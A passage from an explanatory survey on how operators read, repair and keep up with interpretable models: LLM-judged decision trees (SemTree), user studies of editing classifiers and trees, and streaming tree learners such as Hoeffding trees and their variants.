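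So far this has corrected only one listing. The judge is unchanged and could exempt the next vaguely worded supplement in the same way. A more general repair would be to require a probability of at least 0.6 for the exemption, though that might flag genuine children's products when the judge gives a lower probability. The reviewer could instead reword the question so that Yes requires an explicit mention of a minor. The correction could also go into the judge's training data. SemTree exports it for this purpose with the node, the rule version and the reviewer's identity, and checks that the copied phrase occurs in the listing. That check is weak for this fault because no phrase can prove that minors are absent, so the reviewer in the example copied the words that promised height.

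The exemption node was itself a repair. When the judge answered the whole clause as a single question, it flagged 42 of 65 listings, including 24 false positives, and missed no violations. With separate nodes for the claim and the exemption, SemTree produced only 5 false positives but missed 3 of the 18 real violations. The change removed 19 false positives but added 3 misses, so it is worth making unless a miss harms the shop more than about six false positives do. The sample had only 18 violations, so the true rate of misses could be quite different.

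### Repairs to a larger tree

In a bigger test, on the BANKING77 dataset, SemTree had to sort customers' messages to a bank into 77 topics. The first tree had 309 nodes and classified 82.04% of 3,079 messages correctly. Gao and colleagues then repaired it in two steps.

| Version | Accuracy | Wrong decisions | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tree | 82.04% | 553 | 309 |
| New answer threshold | 84.83% | about 467 | 253 |
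| Reworded questions and retrained judge | 86.16% | about 426 | 223 |

The researchers first adjusted the threshold that turns the judge's scores into answers. Previously they had looked at each question by itself, but now they chose the value that made the whole tree most accurate on separate messages. This produced about two thirds of the total improvement without anyone having to review answers.

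For the second step, reviewers examined 122 answers that conflicted with the topic definitions. They confirmed 83 as the judge's mistakes, and these became training data. The researchers also reworded 14 ambiguous questions. The reviewers did not confirm the other 39 answers, about a third, as mistakes, so training the judge on all 122 could have taught it new errors. Because the researchers reworded the questions, retrained the judge and rebuilt the tree together, their results don't show how much each change helped.

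Gao and colleagues also found that 542 of the first tree's 553 wrong decisions had at least one wrong answer on their path. A reviewer can start with those answers, but they may not have caused the wrong decision, as the redundant test on the holiday payment shows. Wrong answers were unusually easy to find in this experiment because the correct topic of a message determines the correct answer to every question. A shop that moderates listings would need people to supply the correct answers.

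### Useless questions and hidden losses

Reading a tree can expose faults that never cause a wrong decision. Gao and colleagues built another tree for ShARC, the dataset behind the tax credit example, and found two nodes where every answer led to the same decision. One node tested whether a condition was not met according to the user's account, but the decision was to request more information whatever the judge answered. The tree-building program had kept both nodes because they separated the past cases slightly, though not enough to change the majority decision on any branch.

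SemTree evaluated these useless questions on 1,786 of the 8,276 test cases, and each evaluation required a call to the judge. An operator could turn both nodes into leaves without changing any decision. She wouldn't need to read the tree to find them, because a program can look for neighbouring leaves that agree, as Ringer and Tokic's pruning method does.

The ShARC test also shows why an operator should not judge a repair by overall accuracy alone. A language model read cases that the tree had got wrong and proposed eight new questions, and SemTree rebuilt the tree with these questions available. Accuracy rose from 64.39% to 67.70%, about the same as the 68.23% that the judge reached when asked for the final decision directly. The rebuilt tree corrected 975 wrong decisions but made 701 new errors on cases the old tree had got right. An operator who saw only the overall accuracy would miss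 these new errors, which a replay would list.

An undo function helps only if the operator can recognise harmful edits. SemTree's editor is a language model that can reword questions, rebuild branches and undo its last change, and it receives the tree's new score after each step. In one recorded session on 128 cases, its first edit raised accuracy from 67.97% to 69.53%. The second lowered it to 66.41%, a loss of four correct decisions, so the editor undid it and rebuilt a different branch. That brought accuracy to 70.31%, three more correct decisions than at the start. Differences this small could easily be due to the choice of cases, so an operator who relied on such a sample might keep a bad edit or undo a good one.

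## What experiments show about people editing learned models

The PEIRS record suggests that a hospital specialist can maintain a large set of rules as part of ordinary work, but it has no comparison group. A few experiments have compared people who can change a learned model with people who can only read it or label its mistakes. They test whether editing improves people's understanding of the model and whether it improves the model's performance, and sometimes only one of these improves.

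### Correcting the explanation

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes a working system based on the approach of the 2010 study with transcripts. The program explains each prediction, and the user can correct the explanation as well as the prediction. Suppose Alice moves a colleague's email about hockey into her sports folder. The program may wrongly learn that everything from this colleague is about sports. If Alice can tell it that the word "hockey" matters, it doesn't have to infer her reason from the move alone.

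Kulesza and colleagues set out principles for explaining a model to users and letting them correct it. An explanation should be sound (not presenting the model as simpler than it is) and complete (leaving out nothing the model uses), without overwhelming the reader. These aims conflict. A surrogate tree for a neural network is easy to read but not sound, and a list of the ten most important features out of 10,000 is short but not complete. For corrections, users should be able to act on the explanation directly and undo any change. The program should always honour their feedback and show what each correction changed, however little that was.

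The researchers built these principles into EluciDebug, which looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders, such as hockey and baseball. It uses a naive Bayes classifier, not a tree or a set of rules. The classifier gives each folder c a score,

score(c) = P(c) × Π P(w | c)^f,

and picks the folder with the higher one. P(c) is the folder's share of the training messages, P(w | c) is how common the word w is in that folder, f is how often w occurs in the new message, and the product runs over all the words that the classifier uses. EluciDebug starts with only ten words so that users can read them all. It shows each word as a pair of bars, one per folder, and users can add words, remove them, or drag a bar up or down.

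EluciDebug has to preserve users' corrections while its classifier keeps learning from newly filed messages. It treats a raised bar as a number of imaginary occurrences of the word. Suppose "goalie" accounts for 2 of the 100 words in the hockey folder, and a user's correction adds 8 imaginary occurrences. Leaving other words' adjustments aside, the word's share rises from 2% to 10 in 108, or about 9%. If the folder later grows to 2,000 words, 40 of them "goalie", the same 8 occurrences would raise the share only from 2% to 2.4%, so the correction would have little effect. EluciDebug avoids this by increasing the imaginary occurrences in proportion to the real ones.

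### What 77 people did with EluciDebug

Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience and gave them 30 minutes to make the program's predictions as accurate as possible. The classifier started with ten labelled messages, and another 1,185 were available for labelling. Forty participants used the full program, and the other 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only file messages in the right folder.

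The 40 people with explanations added 34.5 words on average and removed 7.4 of the original ten. They labelled 47 messages, compared with 182 in the other group, but their classifiers were better, with an average F1 score of 0.85 against 0.77. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier finds most of the messages on a topic and is usually right when it assigns that topic. Each action by someone with explanations improved the score about twice as much as an action by someone in the other group.

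The order reversed when the researchers rebuilt all the classifiers offline, using every word in the labelled messages instead of a short list. Classifiers from people who had only labelled now averaged 0.94, while those from people who had edited averaged 0.87. The labellers' classifiers scored higher because the labellers had supplied almost four times as many examples. They were never ahead after the same number of actions. So editing is the better use of an operator's time when labels are scarce or slow to arrive, as they often are in fraud detection, but it may not be when labels are easy to get. The editing tools also seem to have discouraged people from labelling, since three people with the full program labelled nothing.

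To test understanding, the researchers gave everyone three short messages that a classifier had supposedly learned from, then asked how it would sort twelve more and why. They marked only the reasons. People who had used the full program scored 15.8 out of 24, 52% higher than the others' 10.4.

| What the reason had to mention | Maximum | With explanations | Labelling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with an obvious link to the topic | 8 | 7.3 | 6.7 |
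| Words with no obvious link | 8 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| The relative size of the folders | 8 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Only the difference in the middle row was statistically significant, and it accounts for about three quarters of the total gap. During the test, only the people who had used the full program could see a chart of the important words, like the one in EluciDebug. Part of the gap may therefore come from reading the chart, although both groups had the training messages and could have found the words there. The last row suggests that showing operators a factor on a display may not be enough for them to learn it. EluciDebug had shown the effect of folder size beside every message for half an hour, and most people still could not give it as a reason.

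One group had both the explanations and the means to change the classifier, and the other had neither, so the experiment cannot show whether people learned from seeing how the classifier worked or from changing it.

### Seeing and editing a partner's tree

In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024), 50 people played the cooperative cooking game Overcooked-AI with a computer partner. Each person played four rounds in each of two kitchens. In the first, a barrier divides the players, so they have to pass things to each other. In the second, they can work alone, but soups that mix onions and tomatoes earn more, and these are easier to cook if the players pass ingredients across the counter.

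The researchers gave ten people each kind of partner.

| Partner | Could the player see its tree? | Who could change it between rounds? |
|---|---|---|
| Editable tree | yes | the player |
| Self-revising tree | yes | the machine |
| Fixed visible tree | yes | nobody |
| Fixed hidden tree | no | nobody |
| Neural network | it had no tree | nobody |

Each tree started training with 256 leaves, but after a program had cut the branches that no situation could reach, the first kitchen's tree had two leaves and the second's had three. A leaf holds a probability for each of several actions, such as fetching an onion or putting an ingredient on the counter, so a player who has memorized the tree still can't always predict the partner's next move. Players with an editable tree had unlimited time to change its tests, actions and probabilities, and could extend it to as many as 16 leaves.

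Players who could see the fixed tree did not score measurably better than players with the same tree hidden. With ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, and players could learn most of what a tree with two or three leaves shows by playing a round. The result is still weak evidence against the idea that displaying a model improves performance.

In the second kitchen, players who could edit the tree reached higher scores than players who could only look at it, and they improved significantly from the first round to the last. In the first kitchen, editors' scores fell after the first round and recovered somewhat by the fourth, with no significant gain overall. Individual results varied widely. In the third and fourth rounds in the first kitchen, several editors did better than anyone who played with the neural network. But the editing interface's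 usability score averaged only 58, with a standard deviation of almost 28, and some players rated it below 35. In the second kitchen, players who already knew decision trees improved more.

The neural network was still the best partner overall. In the first kitchen it beat all four kinds of tree. In the second it beat every kind except the editable tree, where the difference was not significant. But the network was stronger from the start, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of readability. With simulated partners, the network had averaged 403 points to the tree's 315 in the first kitchen, and 295 to 171 in the second. Players who edited the tree were therefore starting from a weak policy. In the second kitchen, a simple pair of programs that the researchers wrote by hand to share ingredients scored 408, far more than any group of players.

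### When the machine revised its own tree

The group with the self-revising tree was much like an operator whose system has an updater. After each round, a program used the player's recent moves to adjust a model of how that person plays. It then trained the tree for five minutes to work better with this simulated player, tested the new tree, and went back to the old one if the new one did worse. The player saw the current tree before the next round.

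Like the editors, these players improved significantly over the four rounds in the second kitchen. They did not improve significantly in the first. Their best scores remained well below those of people who played with the neural network. In the second kitchen, they found the collaboration less fluent than the editors did, and they trusted their partner less than people with the network trusted theirs. Paleja and colleagues observe that players generally preferred partners that scored well, so the low ratings may reflect the scores more than the revisions.

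The improvement could have come from better trees, from players getting used to the game and their partner, or both. Players with fixed trees did not improve significantly, which suggests that the revisions helped. However, a significant change in one group and a non-significant change in another do not prove that the groups differ, especially with ten people in each.

It is even harder to say whether showing the revised tree helped. No group had a partner that revised its tree without showing it, so these players have no comparison group. The researchers measured scores, workload and opinions, but did not ask players to predict what the revised tree would do. A player could have learned nothing from the tree and still scored more because the partner had improved. Rereading three leaves after each revision also takes only seconds, while rereading hundreds of rules would take much longer.

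### Writing rules with and without help

The third experiment did test prediction. In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) built CoExplain, a system that runs a neural network and shows the user a decision tree that imitates it. If the user rewrites the tree, CoExplain converts it into a network with the same logic. Each test becomes a pair of artificial neurons, one for "yes" and one for "no", and further layers combine them into paths. CoExplain can then suggest improvements by training this network on data and deriving a new tree from the result. It shows the suggested tree next to the user's, with a list of the changes, and the user can accept all or part of it. Users can choose between new thresholds and a full reorganisation, and can limit the suggestions with penalties and locks.

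Chen and colleagues first watched 14 students edit rules without such help. Most preferred rules that made sense to them over a more accurate rule that the researchers had supplied. They often asked for help with thresholds, since a person may be sure that blood pressure matters to heart disease without knowing which reading should be the cutoff. After several rounds of small changes, some started over with a different set of rules.

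In the main experiment, 43 people from a university worked on three tasks: predicting whether a person's income is high or low, whether a house is expensive, and whether a patient has a high risk of heart disease. Fifteen people could only read the system's tree, 14 could edit it by hand, and 14 could edit it with CoExplain's suggestions. For each of 20 cases per task, every participant guessed what the system would predict, first without seeing the tree and then while looking at it. The table gives the share of correct guesses before and after they saw the tree.

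| Task | Read-only | Manual editing | Assisted editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 66.6%, then 77.1% | 80.6%, then 87.5% | 81.4%, then 91.9% |
| House price | 61.6%, then 61.9% | 82.5%, then 89.6% | 80.6%, then 87.6% |
| Heart disease | 60.5%, then 74.4% | 89.2%, then 92.8% | 84.4%, then 93.9% |

Both editing groups did far better than the readers on every task, with no significant difference between the two. On the house price task, the readers scored a surprising 61.9%, not much better than a coin toss, even though they had the tree in front of them. In the survey by Piltaver and colleagues, people who followed a small tree rarely reached the wrong class. The trees also agreed with the underlying network in about 97% of cases on the house price task, so they were not misleading. People may have overruled the tree where it contradicted their common sense. One participant complained that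 in one branch more bedrooms made a house cheaper. An operator could make the same mistake when predicting what a rule will do.

### Predicting your own rules

These results are weaker evidence for editing than they look, because the editors were predicting rules they had written or approved. One of them told the researchers, "I know the rule well because I created it." Chen and colleagues see this as a benefit and attribute it to the generation effect, the finding that people learn better from what they produce than from what they only read. The generation effect may well contribute, but people who write a rule also know what it says without having learned anything about the original model.

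The design widened the gap further, because the readers had to predict a system that contradicted what they had just been taught, while the editors could make theirs agree with it. Before each task, the researchers taught everyone a "guideline rule", a small tree learned from one part of the data. They trained the read-only system on a different part, such as patients of the other sex, so that it would disagree with this rule. The editors could change the system to follow the guideline, and they mostly did. Trees edited by hand ended up 3.1 changes away from the guideline rule on average, compared with 13.7 for the read-only trees.

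A fairer test would give each reader a tree that some editor had produced. If the editor still predicted its outputs better than the reader did, the advantage would come from the act of editing. It would also be useful to test how well people who had edited one tree could predict the outputs of a tree edited by a colleague, because that is closer to what operators face when they share a system.

The accuracy figures show what the editing did to the system itself.

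| Measure | Read-only | Manual editing | Assisted editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the system's original kind of data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy on the guideline's kind of data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Average editing time | none | 7.18 minutes | 3.36 minutes |

Manual editing raised accuracy on the guideline data by 22 percentage points and lowered it on the other data by 19. The differences between the averages are large, but the overall effect of the type of system on guideline accuracy was not statistically significant. Whether the trade was worthwhile depends on which data the system will handle in use, and Chen and colleagues describe that in two ways. When they define their measures, the guideline data are the target that the user wants the system to serve. When they explain how they split the data, the guideline stands for partial, textbook-like knowledge, and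 the other data stand for the real world. On the second description, editing made the system easier to predict but less accurate on real-world data. The same could happen at the bank if an analyst edited the payment tree to match a fraud manual that thieves had already learned to work around.

Assistance recovered about half of the loss on the original data, kept the gain on the guideline data, and cut editing time by 53%. People accepted almost 90% of the suggested changes, which could mean the suggestions were good or people stopped checking them. Participants' reactions show signs of both. A pharmacy student welcomed a suggested threshold for maximum heart rate because he did not know the normal range. Another participant decided he might as well follow the machine after his chosen attribute kept disappearing from the suggested trees. A third was confused when the program proposed swapping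 two tests he had deliberately ordered.

Members of the assisted group predicted how their trees would behave about as well as people who had written every line themselves, even though a program had partly rewritten the assisted group's trees. This result is relevant to systems with an updater, but the group's members had asked for each revision, seen it next to their own version and approved it a few minutes earlier. Updaters usually don't let operators request, compare or approve revisions in this way.

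Chen and colleagues also compared editing with labelling, as the EluciDebug researchers had. They calculated that someone would have to label 148 of the 460 heart disease cases, which would take about 16 minutes, to match the guideline accuracy that people reached with CoExplain in 3.36 minutes. They simulated the labelling by taking every label from the guideline rule. The result is consistent with the EluciDebug finding that editing achieves more per minute when examples are few, and here too the advantage disappears once there are enough labels.

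### Developers and health professionals

Few of the people in these three experiments maintain models for a living. *AIMEE* (2023) describes two studies, with 23 participants in total, of a tool that lets AI developers explore and change a model through rules. The participants read the rules correctly and reported both advantages and drawbacks of working with them. According to *AIMEE* (2022), an earlier paper on the tool, edits change the model indirectly. The tool uses the edited rules to alter the training data, then retrains the model to reflect the change. The retrained model may not fully follow an edited rule, so the developer has to check how closely it does.

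People with a basic knowledge of programming have also edited learned programs that steer a simulated robot around a grid. Three edits raised the programs' rewards by 97% on average. But the programs had done poorly on all three tasks used in the test, so the result doesn't show whether such people can keep a good program working.

The health professionals in Lee and Teo's *RuleEdit* study are the closest to real operators of any participants in these experiments, though the study's 21 participants also included students. They judged the quality of movement in videos of stroke patients lifting a hand to the mouth, with help from a neural network's rating. Next to this rating, the tool showed the results of three simple rules, each with thresholds on one measurement of the movement. A mismatch between the rules and the rating was a warning that the network might be wrong. These warnings improved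 the joint performance of person and network by 14%, and people less often changed a right answer to a wrong one.

Users could also edit the rules' thresholds. The tool averaged the rules' output with that of the unchanged network, so an edit shifted the final rating without retraining. Each participant worked both with and without a preview of an edit's likely effect on performance and on how the system grouped similar cases. The average local improvement from an edit, meaning the improvement for the patient whose case prompted it, was 36.4% with the preview and 11.5% without it. When Lee and Teo pooled edits into one update for all patients, performance could fall.

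The bank's May and June edits to the payment tree went wrong in a similar way, since each made sense on its own. A preview therefore has to cover other people's cases too, and somebody has to rerun it on the combined edits.

### How far the participants resemble operators

The case for letting people edit a model, rather than only read it, is strongest when they know something the model lacks. Players in the second kitchen knew that sharing ingredients would help, but their tree didn't share them. EluciDebug's users knew which words relate to hockey, while the classifier had been trained on only ten messages. In CoExplain, the participants' knowledge came from the wrong part of the data, and their edits moved the system towards that knowledge just as effectively. People who can edit a model will bring it closer to what they believe, which repairs it only if they are right.

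The evidence on reading is more mixed than the Overcooked result suggests. In the CoExplain study, looking at the tree raised readers' share of correct guesses by 10.5 percentage points for income and 13.9 for heart disease, but hardly at all for house prices, so reading can evidently improve prediction without any editing. Paleja and colleagues measured team scores instead, and understanding the partner better improves those only if the player can turn that understanding into better moves.

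Most participants in these experiments were young and worked on small models for about an hour. The Overcooked players were 18 to 32 years old and mostly studied engineering, and the average age in the CoExplain experiment was 22. No one worked with more than a few dozen conditions or had to deal with the effects of an edit after the session. A fraud analyst has the advantage of knowing the business and reading the same rules every week, but she may also be more confident than a student when she is wrong. Familiarity with decision trees helped people in the second kitchen, so an analyst or nurse who has never worked with one may benefit less from an editor than an engineering student does.

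The greatest difference is that operators mostly inherit their rules. The CoExplain editors had written theirs a few minutes earlier. Someone who takes over a tree from a colleague, or returns to one that an updater has revised many times, is more like the readers, who had to predict somebody else's logic while holding conflicting ideas, and who did worst. None of these experiments tested whether people could find a fault in a tree that they had once understood but that had changed while they were away.

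## How other components revise the structure

How much an operator has to relearn after time away depends on what the updaters changed. They can rewrite most of the payment tree without changing any decisions, or change many decisions by altering something outside the tree.

### Three revisions of the payment tree

Suppose nightly retraining produces a tree that tests the merchant first, then the location, and then the amount if the first two tests don't settle the decision. The holiday payment now reaches "hold" after two tests, because the merchant is new and the card is abroad, and its trace no longer includes the redundant test on the amount. The wedding cake payment used to need two tests and now needs three, including a redundant one on the location. The tree still holds a payment when at least two of the three conditions are true, so every decision stays the same, and so does every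 abductive and contrastive explanation. But the operator's notes about leaf 5 are now useless, because the new tree has no leaf that receives the same payments.

Now suppose an updater leaves the order alone and lowers the threshold from 500 euros to 400. Printouts of the two versions would differ by one digit, but payments between 400 and 500 euros now count as large. If exactly one of the other two conditions is true, the tree now holds such a payment, which it used to let through. It still holds the payment if both are true and still lets it through if neither is.

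An upstream change can alter a tree's decisions while leaving its printout identical. Suppose the component that computes "card abroad" used to check the customer's location and now checks where the merchant is registered. A customer at home pays 700 euros to a familiar online shop registered in Ireland. Her payment used to reach leaf 3 ("pass") and now reaches leaf 2 ("hold"). Another customer, on holiday in Spain, orders a 300-euro lamp from a new shop back home. The tree used to hold his payment and now passes it.

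| Revision | Change in the tree's text | Change in its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering the tests | Nearly every line | None |
| Moving the threshold from 500 to 400 euros | One digit | Some payments between 400 and 500 euros go from "pass" to "hold" |
| Redefining "abroad" upstream | None | Payments can change in either direction |

The amount of changed text is therefore a poor guide to how much an operator has to relearn. Real updaters also mix these revisions, as methods for learning trees from a stream of cases do.

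### A tree that learns from each payment

CART needs all the past cases at once, whereas an online learner uses each case as it arrives and then discards it. The standard online method for trees is the Hoeffding tree, which Domingos and Hulten introduced in 2000.

It starts with a single leaf, which gives every payment the commonest outcome so far. The leaf keeps counts instead of cases: for each answer to each condition, how many payments were fraudulent and how many were not. From these counts the program can work out each condition's information gain, the measure that SemTree also uses. At regular intervals it compares the best condition with the second best and has to decide whether the lead is real or just luck. For this it uses the Hoeffding bound,

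ε = √( R² ln(1/δ) / 2n ),

where n is the number of cases the leaf has received, R is the range of the measure (1 for information gain with two outcomes), and δ is the accepted risk of being wrong. If the lead is larger than ε, the leaf becomes a test on the best condition.

*Leveraging Plasticity in Incremental Decision Trees* (Heyden, Gomes and colleagues, 2024) uses δ = 0.001 and a check every 200 cases. With these settings, ε is 0.131 after 200 payments. If "merchant new" has a gain of 0.15 and "amount over 500 euros" has 0.09, the lead of 0.06 is smaller than ε, so the program waits. If the lead stays at 0.06, it is large enough at 1,000 payments, when ε has fallen to 0.059. The leaf then becomes a test on the merchant, with two new leaves below it that start counting from zero.

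Two conditions with nearly equal gains could delay a split almost indefinitely. Hoeffding trees therefore have a tie threshold, and once ε falls below it, the program splits on whichever condition is ahead. With the same δ and a tie threshold of 0.05, ε falls below the threshold at the check after 1,400 payments. The bank's rule could easily produce such a tie because its three conditions are interchangeable. If they are about equally common, chance determines which one goes to the top, and a bank that restarted the learner might get a tree that makes the same decisions but orders the conditions differently.

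An operator watching this tree sees no change for 1,000 payments, and then one leaf turns into a question, which stays. *Emergent and Unspecified Behaviors in Streaming Decision Trees* (2020) explains that a node that has split only passes cases down to the nodes below. What the operator has learned about the upper branches therefore remains true, which makes the plain Hoeffding tree the easiest of these methods to keep up with, at least until it gets too big to read.

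However, early mistakes are permanent. *Extremely Fast Decision Tree* (Manapragada, Webb and Salehi, 2018) points out that the bound limits the risk that the second-best condition is really better than the chosen one, but not the risk that some other condition is better. That risk grows with the number of conditions.

### Splits that the program takes back

The Extremely Fast Decision Tree splits early and revises its splits later. It compares the best condition with not splitting. In the example, the gain of 0.15 exceeds the threshold of 0.131 at the first check, so the tree adds the merchant test after 200 payments instead of 1,000.

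The program keeps counting at that node. Suppose that after 2,000 payments the amount has a gain of 0.14 and the merchant has a gain of 0.09. This lead of 0.05 exceeds ε, which is now 0.042, so the program makes the amount the top test and deletes everything below it. An operator who had studied a tree with 12 leaves in the morning could find one test and two leaves in the afternoon.

Manapragada and colleagues prove that if the pattern in the data never changes, this tree approaches the one that an ordinary algorithm would build from unlimited data. They add that an unusual run of cases can still displace the right test for a while. An operator who finds a new test at the top therefore can't assume that the underlying pattern has changed.

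Deleting a subtree also makes the tree's decisions less accurate. On one artificial stream, Heyden and colleagues saw accuracy fall by almost 50% and take about 30,000 cases to recover. They found such drops to be common. Their method, PLASTIC, reorders the subtree instead of deleting it. It can do this because the order of the tests along a path does not affect where the path leads.

Suppose PLASTIC has to move the merchant test to the top of the payment tree. It first separates the six paths. The path to leaf 4 never tests the merchant, so the program adds that test at the end, with "pass" on both sides. It then moves the merchant test to the start of every path and rejoins the paths. The new tree decides every payment as before but has seven leaves instead of six. One of its tests is useless, because a payment of 500 euros or less to a known merchant is now tested on location and passes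 either way.

The customers notice nothing, but the operator has to learn a new tree from scratch, and it is slightly harder to read. PLASTIC improved the worst-case accuracy of the Extremely Fast Decision Tree by up to 50%, which is a good reason for a bank to prefer PLASTIC. Numerical thresholds make the reordering less exact. If a node in the subtree tests the amount against a different threshold from the wanted one, the program changes that threshold and removes any branch that cases can no longer reach, which can change decisions.

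### Subtrees grown in the background

The methods described so far assume that the right rule stays the same. Concept drift is a change in the data over time, such as thieves switching from large purchases to small ones. *Approximating splits for decision trees quickly in sparse data streams* (2026) describes an early response to drift. The program evaluates each test in the tree on a sliding window of recent cases. If a test is no longer the best one for its node, the program grows an alternative subtree there, and this subtree may replace the old one.

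The Hoeffding Adaptive Tree, published in 2009, instead monitors accuracy at the nodes. If accuracy falls in the branch for small payments, the program starts a second subtree there and trains it on new payments, while the old subtree continues to make the decisions. The second subtree replaces the old one once it has received enough cases and is more accurate. According to *On-device edge learning for IoT data streams* (2025), this preserves useful information that would be lost by cutting a branch back to a single leaf.

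The operator sees no change while the new subtree grows, and then a whole branch changes at once. The displayed tree is correct throughout, but it doesn't show that a replacement is nearly ready.

A change in an upstream component can set off the same process. When "abroad" starts to include foreign online shops, the tree makes more mistakes in the branches that test the location. The program cannot distinguish this from a change in the thieves' habits, so it grows a new subtree to compensate for the new meaning. The operator then finds unfamiliar tests in the tree, and nothing in the tree shows that the location component caused them.

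These revisions may also arrive late. Heyden and colleagues assume, as is usual, that the learner gets the correct outcome with each case. But the bank takes time to confirm fraud, so the tree an operator reads in April could reflect what thieves did in March.

### Revisions that come with a reason

Haug, Broelemann and Kasneci (2022), in *Dynamic Model Tree for Interpretable Data Stream Learning*, argue that people must be able to understand how a tree changes, even if it is small at every moment. The model should let them find out, for example, why it split a certain node at a certain time. The paper's method, the Dynamic Model Tree, has two properties meant to help with this.

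The first property, consistency with parent splits, rules out any split that would increase the tree's estimated loss. The second, model minimality, means that if a simpler subtree would give the same loss, the program keeps the simpler one. The program therefore removes any branch that stops reducing the loss. This also lets the tree adapt to drift without a separate drift detector.

Each node contains a small formula, a logistic model, which gives a probability of fraud from a weighted sum of the facts. The loss is the sum of −ln p over the cases, where p is the probability that the formula gave to what actually happened. To avoid constant small revisions, the program splits a leaf only if the loss falls by at least

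k − ln t,

where k is the number of adjustable values in one formula and t is a tolerance that the designer chooses. With the bank's three conditions, k is 4, for three weights and a constant. If t is 0.001, the loss must fall by 10.9. Suppose a split would raise p from 0.50 to 0.55 for every payment. Each payment then contributes 0.095 to the improvement, and the split goes ahead after 115 payments. (Haug and colleagues recommend a far smaller t, which makes the tree slower to change.) An operator who asks why the branch appeared can get a real answer, namely how much better it predicted the latest payments. Whether she would find that answer useful is another matter, and the experiments did not involve any readers.

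With this method, the bank's "at least two of three" rule needs no splits, because one formula with equal weights can express it by giving a point for each true condition and holding the payment at two or more points. This is easier to read than a tree with six leaves. The method's main weakness is that the program adjusts the weights with every new batch of cases, so the formula can gradually change for months while the tree's structure stays the same.

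The researchers compared the method with three of the trees described above on 13 streams of data. The table gives averages.

| Method | Splits | Adjustable values | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Hoeffding tree | 188.5 | 378 | 0.70 |
| Hoeffding Adaptive Tree | 47.6 | 103 | 0.69 |
| Extremely Fast Decision Tree | 27.0 | 55 | 0.73 |
| Dynamic Model Tree | 17.7 | 290 | 0.78 |

The Dynamic Model Tree had the fewest splits and the best predictions, but more than five times as many adjustable values as the Extremely Fast Decision Tree. Which of the two is easier to read depends on whether the operator prefers tests or weights. A basic Hoeffding tree with a simple statistical model in each leaf scored almost as well, at 0.77, but averaged 679 splits by the researchers' count. These counts measure the size of the trees but not how often their tests changed, which matters just as much to an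 operator who has to keep up with them. On two streams, the Hoeffding Adaptive Tree's predictions temporarily worsened after it removed branches near the top. Those removals would also have given an operator the most to relearn.

### Where the research has gone since

Researchers who study learning from streams have recently given little attention to people who read the trees. In *Hoeffding adaptive splitting trees for data stream classification with concept drift*, Assis, Barddal and Enembreck (2026) design trees for use in ensembles, where many trees vote. They start from an earlier method that splits a leaf only when a change detector reports a change in the leaf's error rate or its mix of outcomes. An operator could look up the cause of such a split. But in an ensemble, the detectors tend to go off at about the same time in every tree, which makes the trees too similar to be useful together.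 Assis and colleagues therefore restore the Hoeffding tree's regular checks and keep the detectors. This makes the ensemble more accurate, partly because its trees differ, but an operator who had to read the trees would not want them to differ.

Regularly retraining a tree on recent cases may be more accurate than revising a single tree bit by bit. *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) tested a range of methods on 24 streams. Ordinary decision trees, retrained from scratch every 50 cases using only the latest 500, ranked above all the online trees, which learn case by case. They did so even though the online trees could learn from each case immediately, while the retrained trees had to make 50 predictions between updates. But the online trees did noticeably better on three streams, including one of electricity prices.

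For the operator, this is about the worst way to revise a tree. A bank with 1,000 payments a day would get 20 new trees a day, and nothing in the procedure makes a new tree resemble the last one. Some might only reorder the previous tree, but she would have to compare them to find out.

The best-ranked method in the test, a Time Neutralising Tree trained on the latest 500 cases, also builds a new tree from scratch every 50 cases. At each node, it checks whether a case's arrival date separates the outcomes better than any condition does. If so, it drops the older cases that no longer match the recent ones. A later tree can use the dropped cases again if the old pattern returns and they are still among the latest 500. A variant that stores every past case could even reuse payments from last Christmas. The finished tree contains no test on time, so an operator can't see from it which cases the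 program ignored.

Lourenço, Gama and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning of Evolving Data Streams with Tabular Foundational Models*, replace the tree with a pre-trained neural network that receives a changing selection of past cases as examples. They report that it beat ensembles of Hoeffding trees on every benchmark with drift. Revising this system means swapping some examples for others, and it has no structure that a person can read.

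### When another model starts answering the questions

The renamed bakery and the varenicline spray were upstream changes that affected particular cases. SemTree reports figures for a much larger change, replacing the judge that answers its questions. Gao and colleagues asked an old judge, which ran locally, and a new one from an outside provider the same question about the same 5,243 cases.

| Answer | Old judge | New judge |
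|---|---|---|
| Yes | 199 | 2,156 |
| No | 5,044 | 1,843 |
| Unknown | 0 | 1,244 |

The old judge answered No 3,201 more times than the new one, so at least that many cases (61%) must have received a different answer. The two judges interpreted an identically worded question very differently, but these counts don't show which was right.

A tree built for the old judge was correct on 47.87% of 8,276 test cases when the new judge answered its questions. A tree built on the new judge's answers was correct on 64.39%. The new tree's top question was one on which the two judges often disagreed. The old judge had answered No to it 96% of the time, so it could have separated few cases in a tree built on those answers.

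The gap of 16.5 percentage points combines the effect of rebuilding with any effect of using different questions. The old tree was built from a pool of 20 questions and the new one from 12. A fair test would rebuild the tree from the original 20. Gao and colleagues also give no score for the old tree with its old judge, so these figures don't show how much accuracy was lost when the judge was replaced. However, the answers differ so much that the mismatch probably explains at least some of the gap.

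SemTree automatically rebuilds the tree when someone replaces the judge. This is sensible, but the operator then has to choose between the old tree and the rebuilt one. She can still read the old tree, but its questions no longer mean what they did when she learned it. The rebuilt tree is likely to make better decisions, but she has to start reading again. When the merchant database or the location component changes, she may not get this choice, because the team that changes it may not know her tree exists.

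### Rules that agents write for themselves

Some systems now write their own rules in ordinary prose. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps, often with the help of other software. Its designers can let it keep a file of lessons, which the model receives at the start of each new task. An agent that helps the bank's reviewers might note that customers often announce trips by email, and that it should look for such an email before recommending a hold. Adding a lesson changes only the text file, which anyone can read, and leaves the model's weights the same.

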